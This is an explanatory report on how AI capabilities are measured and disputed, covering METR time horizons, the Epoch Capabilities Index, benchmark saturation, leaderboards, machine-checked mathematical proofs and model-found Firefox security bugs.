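The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the collection had too few tasks that were hard for the model. To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the interval's upper end of 66 hours is far beyond anything METR tested. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still concluded from it that her median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 had been much too low.

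When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This model was the last on the chart in its old form.

### Doubts about the tasks and the timings

The shortage of long tasks was already a problem in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original results, pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the best models of the time. Passing one or two more of them could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. METR largely agrees. It said in a January note that it had put quality before quantity because tasks and human timings are very expensive, and that the small number was "now becoming a problem". Time Horizon 1.1 partly fixed this by roughly doubling the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, to 31, but METR had timed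 people on only 5 of these and used estimates for the rest.

Even when METR has timings, they come from a few people who differ a lot in speed. In a March note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than METR thinks, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to be among them. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

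METR also leaves out attempts in which the person failed. This has the opposite effect, because a failure after several hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failures would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It isn't clear which of these two errors is larger, so the timings alone give no good reason to think that the published horizons are too long or too short.

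The way METR fits the curve can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was flatter because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also found a mistake in its calculation that had made the curves too flat and exaggerated recent models' 50% horizons. Correcting it in March cut them by up to 20%.

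Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that this roughly holds for most task lengths but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. This weakens the case that models improved greatly as their horizons rose from 2 to 30 minutes. It does not make the later gains less impressive, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

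### Training for the test

About 15% of METR's task collection is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so companies could in principle train their models on those tasks. When METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, most changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, which includes a task that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 never did.

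METR concluded that the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Memorisation of the public tasks could also explain it, but METR's simple checks found no sign of this, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Another explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work in general. Both 7 and 12 hours lie within the published interval, so readers who took the interval seriously would not have been misled.

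*How to game the METR plot* argues that the time horizon could rise faster than ability at other kinds of work, even if nobody cheats and companies never see METR's tasks. Most of the tasks between one and four hours were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which companies already wanted their models to do well, and they could buy or generate thousands of similar tasks for training. METR concedes much of this in its January note. Companies can train on any task that can be checked automatically, so to avoid overestimating real-world ability METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own, which is hard.

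### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite correct result. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

Horizons also differ between fields. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. This is awkward for METR because better-paid jobs should usually take longer, and the note's author could not explain the result.

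In November 2026 OpenAI and Google published data on how well their models do the work their employees give them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about current ability. Naam put the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

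Naam inferred those benchmark-based figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number; METR did not measure them. But the gap remains when METR's own measurements are used. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which is about 12 times the OpenAI figure and 21 times the Google one, even though the company data come from later models. Some of the gap may reflect assignments that nobody could have completed as given, an objection that Naam discusses, but it would take a great many of them to explain a twelvefold difference.

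The chart and the company data can both be right. A model may reliably finish a three-hour programming exercise that comes with a full description and a test to pass, yet often disappoint an engineer who asks for 20 minutes' work in a few words. Performance on such exercises does not measure performance on the engineer's requests, and METR has warned against treating it as if it did since it began publishing horizons.

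### Why the trend is firmer than any single horizon

METR's January note defends the growth rate much more strongly than the individual horizons. The author could not say whether Opus 4.5's horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in asking whether a new model's horizon was 10% or 20% above the last one's. The aim had always been to estimate how fast horizons grow.

Measurement errors can affect the growth rate much less than they affect a single model's horizon. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, AI would have reached each horizon one doubling time later than reported, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The longest tasks are also about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so a factor-of-two error at one end has little effect on the estimated growth rate. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,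 while a systematic error in the human timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This defence fails if the errors grow or shrink with task length. METR's economist Tom Cunningham raised this possibility about the longest tasks, few of which have human timings. If METR overestimates their length more than that of shorter tasks, some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 was not real. ErnestScribbler raised a related concern, that METR may have assigned its strongest professionals to the hardest tasks. That would make those tasks look too short and hide some of the progress. Outsiders cannot test this without unreleased METR data, which ErnestScribbler has requested. The trend since 2019 is therefore well supported, but the speed of recent growth is less certain.

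### Why people with opposing views use it

The time horizon gave people a unit they could use without first studying a benchmark. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for different kinds of tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. The unit also covers a longer period than an ordinary benchmark, which may saturate within two or three years. METR's chart runs from GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds at most, to models that can do a day's work. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of tests, but its scores have no everyday meaning.

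METR's position as a nonprofit that doesn't sell models helped too. The New York Times called it "the world's informal A.I. umpire". It publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so Nguyen and Fithian could refit the curves. Many of the most damaging figures about the horizon come from METR's own staff. Critics can look up, for example, how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on public tasks.

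People have used the chart in very different ways. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped make climate change a public issue. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, and probably also persuaded investors that AI would pay off. The UN's scientific panel on AI has also used it. Naam rejects the forecasts people have drawn from the chart but credits METR with understanding the gap between its tasks and real work and trying to close it.

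These people could agree that the best models now complete far longer self-contained software tasks than the best models of a year ago, and that this ability has grown exponentially. They disagree about how much this growth matters beyond such tasks.

### What METR measures now

METR still publishes horizons for leading models, but there was a gap of about six months. Its old chart had no figures for several notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record. When Anthropic asked for an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not find an upper limit to its ability. METR instead combined the results with earlier trends and some information from Anthropic,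 and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

The November update restored the horizon by adding much longer tasks. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, understandably, since paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive. But using estimates weakens the connection to observed human work that made the measure attractive. "About a working week" is therefore a rougher figure than "about two hours" was in 2025, even if the trend continues smoothly.

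METR also added tasks that have no automatic check. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still earned a grade from METR of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new kinds of test and was not surprised by the results. There are too few of these tasks to support a trend line, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

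A different approach measures how much a model helps the person using it. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had up to eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike METR's earlier productivity trial, the pilot compared two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also covered only one task, an optimisation problem.

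METR has also begun to study AI's effect inside a company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on extensive access to internal evidence and concluded, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. This is closer to what people want to know than any time horizon, but much harder for others to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

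## How do capability indices combine many tests into one number?

A capability index reuses results from existing benchmarks in many fields. METR's time horizon, by contrast, comes mainly from software tasks, and METR has to create longer tasks whenever the existing ones become too easy for models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

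### How soon single tests wear out

A capability index can remain useful after individual benchmarks in it stop distinguishing the best models, which often happens quickly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the uncertainty expected in that gap given the limited number of questions. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart and close to 0 when they are far apart. The saturation index was at least 0.7, which the study counts as high, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

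New benchmarks had saturated only somewhat less often than old ones: 43% of those less than two years old, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more questions tended to stay useful for longer, and those that experts had put together seemed to as well.

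The figure of 29 depends heavily on the study's choice to treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n. The study does this because a few very large benchmarks would otherwise look almost immune to saturation. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a test of 400 questions. The index is 0.86, which is high, if the test is counted as having 20 questions (√400), but only 0.05 if all 400 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks saturate first than of how many are already saturated.

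Outdated benchmarks are an especially serious problem for laws and official guidance that name particular tests. In their summary of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) point out that governments often can't update such lists as fast as the tests become outdated. The worst case is a saturated test that was never very valid, because its high scores make a question about AI's abilities look settled when it isn't.

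### From many scores to one scale

The ECI borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. Its central equation is:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same logistic function that METR uses, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

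If two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are 1 and 3, a model of capability 2 should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A model of capability 3 should score 88% and 50%.

The same equation can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A took only the easier benchmark and scored 73%, while model B took only the harder one and scored 50%. Results from other models that took both show that the second benchmark is two units harder than the first. That puts A at 2 and B at 3, so B ranks higher despite its lower raw score. It also implies that B would have scored 88% on A's test.

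Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The public index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing. Scores closer to 0% or 100% reveal little about how far a model's capability is above or below a test's difficulty.

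The slopes matter because some benchmarks separate models much more sharply than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems) and the first ARC-AGI. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would therefore think progress was much faster than someone who watched only WeirdML would.

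Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and takes the rest from outside sources, whose test setups vary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that when a model has several results on one benchmark, the ECI uses the best. The ECI therefore tends to reflect what a model can do with a good setup, and a customer using default settings may see weaker performance.

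A single number also hides what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

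### How big is a point?

The benchmark results don't determine the ECI's zero or the size of a point. The equation would predict the same scores if Epoch doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or if it added 10 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, which used a different convention, the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so a gap of 0.84 became 20 points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20.

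After fixing two models' capability values, researchers must still choose the shape of the curve that relates capability to test scores. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% each take one unit of capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data just as well. On the straight line, the second improvement is only about two thirds as large as the first.

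The choice of curve probably has little effect on the order of the models, since a higher score means more capability either way. It matters more for judging whether one release was a bigger step than another, or whether progress is speeding up. Those judgments depend on a point meaning the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, which benchmark scores alone can't show.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

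Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch analyzed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted a line with a single bend to the scores of the 17 that set a record when they came out.

The bent line fits better than a straight one, and usually still did when Epoch randomly resampled the records. The size of the change is much less certain. Epoch's 90% intervals run from 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and from 13 to 18 after it, so progress may have become anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast.

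Epoch connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, just after the interval for the bend, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024. A jump in September could still produce an apparent bend in April, because a line without gaps can follow a sudden jump only by starting to climb before it.

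Later work supports this reading. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether the pace of progress changed once or is still increasing. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

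Apparent accelerations in this kind of data call for some caution. When Ho and colleagues tested an earlier detection method on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, the same method estimated that progress had become 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of a doubling. Epoch's later reports used different and more careful comparisons, so the 38% false-positive rate does not apply to them directly.

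### Could two trackers share one error?

Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, which Epoch treats as support for its own finding. The two measures track each other closely. In Ho and colleagues' data, models' estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their time horizons, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

Whether this confirms the acceleration depends on how independent the two trackers are. Benchmark writers choose problems that current models can almost solve, since a test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use. Many of the problems they wrote for recent models were in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the answers. Companies train reasoning models on the same kinds of problems, also because the answers can be checked. If progress sped up only on these problems, both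 trackers could wrongly show a general acceleration.

METR's curve uses the same equation as the ECI, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, scores can rise faster as models move to the newer tests, even if the models are improving steadily. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for this, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. METR fits one slope across all of a model's tasks, from those that take people seconds to those that take a day, so its estimates are less protected against this effect.

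Epoch AI has looked for this kind of error. Besides the ECI and the time horizon, its April 2026 report examined an index of mathematics benchmarks and one built from WeirdML. Progress sped up on the mathematics index but stayed steady on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on those conditions in training, so this is the result one would expect if the acceleration were limited to the skills they train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in pace. Epoch also cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

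Ho and colleagues also checked for deliberate gaming by comparing models' estimated capability on benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported with that on benchmarks they had not. Estimated capability was slightly higher on the reported ones, by less than three months' worth of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. This eases the worry that companies tune models for particular tests, but it doesn't address the objection above, because a benchmark that no company reports can still consist of the sort of problem companies train on.

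The acceleration in mathematics and programming looks real. The agreement between Epoch and METR is some further evidence for it, though weaker than two independent measurements would be. It is very little evidence of an acceleration in everything else people want AI to do.

### Trackers that weigh other things

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a set of benchmarks on each model itself and combines the scores using weights that it chooses. This avoids most of the guesswork in the ECI, because the models have taken the same tests under similar conditions. But the company has to replace tests as they saturate, and scores from different versions of its index are not comparable. The ECI can keep old benchmarks, though they add less information. The choice of index may not matter much for broad questions. *Frontier Lag* was able to replace the ECI with the Artificial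 Analysis index for 55% of the 18,574 papers it examined, and two of its main results still had the same direction.

Leaderboards such as LMArena rank models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns many of these votes into ratings like those used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings is easy to interpret because it reflects how often people prefer one model's answers to the other's. But people may prefer an answer because it is longer, friendlier or better laid out, and most can't tell whether a difficult proof is correct.

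Companies can also exploit how a leaderboard works. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best rating benefits from luck, even if all the versions are equally good. LMArena disputed parts of the paper's analysis. User votes can still help a company learn which chatbot customers will like, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model can do dangerous chemistry.

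Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, collects other people's benchmark results without combining them into a single score for each model. It also includes figures on investment, regulation and public opinion. Keeping the results separate lets readers see where AI has improved quickly and where it has improved slowly, which a combined number would hide. But because the report comes out only once a year, it misses newer models. Epoch's September 2026 data list more than a dozen from July and August alone, all released after that year's AI Index.

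The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, starts from human abilities instead of existing tests. For its AI Capability Indicators, experts rate AI in nine areas, including language, social interaction, creativity and robotics, on a five-level scale whose top level is the full range of human ability. In the first version, from June 2025, they rated AI at level 2 or 3 in every area. A minister can easily understand these ratings, which cover abilities most benchmarks omit, such as handling physical objects. But the levels are too coarse to separate two leading models, and expert panels work slowly. The experts rated AI at level 2 in problem solving fifteen months before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

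The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, has access to models before their release, which the other trackers mostly lack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of its own tests and concentrated on abilities that matter for security. The models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time on average, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Outsiders can't repeat tests on models and tasks that aren't public, so readers have to take the institute's results on trust, whereas Epoch publishes its data and code.

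Anthropic keeps a private index that uses an adapted version of Epoch's method and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, though both indices are called ECI.

### Where the rankings differ

By 1 September 2026 the leading models were too close for the ECI to rank with any confidence. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 first with 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7, Claude Opus 5 with 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the other three scores. Anthropic could truthfully advertise first place even though Epoch had found no clear leader.

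Positions this close can also change when Epoch uses different benchmark results for the same models, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. In Epoch's analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point.

Trackers disagree more when they test different things. The disagreements are easiest to see among 2025 models, because METR published few horizons for most of 2026. The figures below all come from the data behind Epoch's acceleration analysis, and the horizons are those METR calculated before it expanded its task collection.

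| Model | ECI | METR 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 143.8 | 1 hour 54 minutes |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on the ECI, but METR gives Opus 4.1 a horizon almost three times as long. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are level on the ECI, but Opus 4.5 has twice the horizon. The uncertainty is large enough that either difference could be due to chance. Still, the Claude model does better on METR's tasks in both pairs, which fits Ho and colleagues' finding that Claude models are strong at programming and weak with images. METR's tasks are mostly software, whereas reading images well also raises a model's ECI score.

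Some of the difference may come from reasoning effort. Epoch's data list GPT-5 at high effort for the ECI and at medium effort for METR, and the medium setting could have shortened its METR time horizon.

For a software company choosing between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 in August 2025, METR's figures would have been a better guide than the ECI. For a company that needed a model to read photographs, a benchmark such as GeoBench would have been better than either. The model at the top of the ECI would also probably not have stayed there long. GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted little more than three months.

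## Which kinds of evidence have ended arguments about what AI can do?

People still dispute what time horizons and capability indices show, but some other evidence has persuaded even those with good reason to doubt it. How persuasive it is seems to depend largely on how much of it an outsider can check. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 were easy to check, claims about finding flaws in software were harder, and claims about how much AI speeds up programmers have been harder still.

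### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written as computer code, in enough detail for a program to confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. Many mathematicians use a language called Lean for this. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. For example, if the definition of a fluid were subtly wrong, Lean would correctly verify a theorem about something else. But the statement and its definitions are usually a small part of the file, so experts can read them much faster than they could referee the whole argument.

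The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D are that a flow can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found such a breakdown in 88 hours.

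At first nobody outside OpenAI could check the result. The Next Web reported that day that OpenAI had described it on a press call without publishing the proof. OpenAI then posted a paper and a Lean version that established C and D. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, writing and verifying the Lean version took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The search had used roughly 880,000 agent-hours and cost millions of dollars, but a sceptic needed only the published files to check the result. Scientific American wrote that the Lean check all but guarantees that the proof is correct.

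A promised Lean proof does not end an argument. In January, Freeman (2026) asked a forum of Lean users, in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, where to follow a claimed proof that the Navier-Stokes equations are well behaved. One member pointed out that the promised Lean file was missing, and the equations turned out not to be well behaved.

The argument about OpenAI's result soon became mostly about credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. The method came from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year developing it with Anthropic's models. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations, which describe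 fluids without friction, can break down. OpenAI's agents started work on 1 September.

This quarrel matters for capability only because it concerns whether the agents found the method themselves. If they were given it, they showed that they could carry a promising approach through to the end, but finding it would have shown more originality. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle which happened, because the evidence is in OpenAI's records of what its staff knew and what they told the agents. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force, which also has a computer-checkable version. Terence Tao (2026) discussed the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

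OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released on 26 October, was even harder to doubt. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number δ above zero such that no algorithm can always solve the problem in fewer than 2^(δn) steps. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that beats this limit for any such δ, however small, once n is large enough. The algorithm may still be far too slow to be useful, and the larger question of whether P equals NP remains open.

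Lance Fortnow (2026), a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic would have gained from finding a mistake in its rival's work, but it published its own refutation of the hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October.

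The same day, OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November.

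Expert judgment matters more in this case because it is harder to say what the theorem should be. Lean can confirm that an object meets a formal definition, but people who know the physics have to decide whether the definition captures what physicists mean by the theory. Most readers therefore have to trust the committee. One reason to trust it is that it was willing to criticise OpenAI. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) objected that the company had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

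A Lean file also doesn't show who or what wrote it. Quanta Magazine notes that the Navier–Stokes agents ran on a model the public cannot use, so outsiders cannot repeat the search. They have to take OpenAI's word that agents found the proof, and Anthropic's word that its model found the 3-SAT algorithm without human input. But hardly anyone would find it easier to believe that people at two companies secretly solved several of the most famous problems in their fields within two months and credited the work to software. The results ended the argument about whether AI could make major discoveries in mathematics, which "Common Ground" had expected to remain out of reach until at least 2029.

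### Finding flaws in software

Anthropic's (2026) claim about Claude Mythos Preview was much harder to check. When the company announced the model on 7 April, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic could not safely publish them all, because attackers can use a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Instead, it gave the model to a limited group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first. Everyone else had to rely on people with access to the model to check the claim.

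UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports one of the first outside tests of the model. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that required breaking into a purpose-built system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. UK AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

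The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial system.

That failure was out of date within about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*,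 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though UK AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser gave better evidence than tests on purpose-built systems of what a model can find in software that experts have searched for years. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla as saying the model was "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The model's advantage was in how many bugs it found and how quickly.

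Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that critics noticed Mozilla's official security notice credited Claude with only three vulnerabilities. About two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla explained the difference in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff into a few entries, and three such entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, including all 271 attributed to Claude Mythos. The three credited to Claude in the notice were separate bugs that Anthropic had reported earlier. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It also published 12 of the detailed bug reports, which it normally keeps private for months.

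This answered the counting objection, but Mozilla acknowledged that a high rating does not mean an attacker could take over the browser. Mozilla bases its ratings on how the software fails and rarely builds a working attack to confirm them. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs. The figure of 271 is therefore good evidence that AI can find flaws, but weaker evidence that it can exploit them.

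The model's share of the credit is harder to determine. Mozilla had built software that directs models to particular files, has them test suspected bugs and filters the results, and this software had already found many bugs with Opus 4.6. Firefox's security fixes rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April. Going by Mozilla's breakdown, Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of April's bugs, and other models using the same software found fewer than 40. That suggests a large improvement in the model, though Mozilla did not compare the models under equal conditions.

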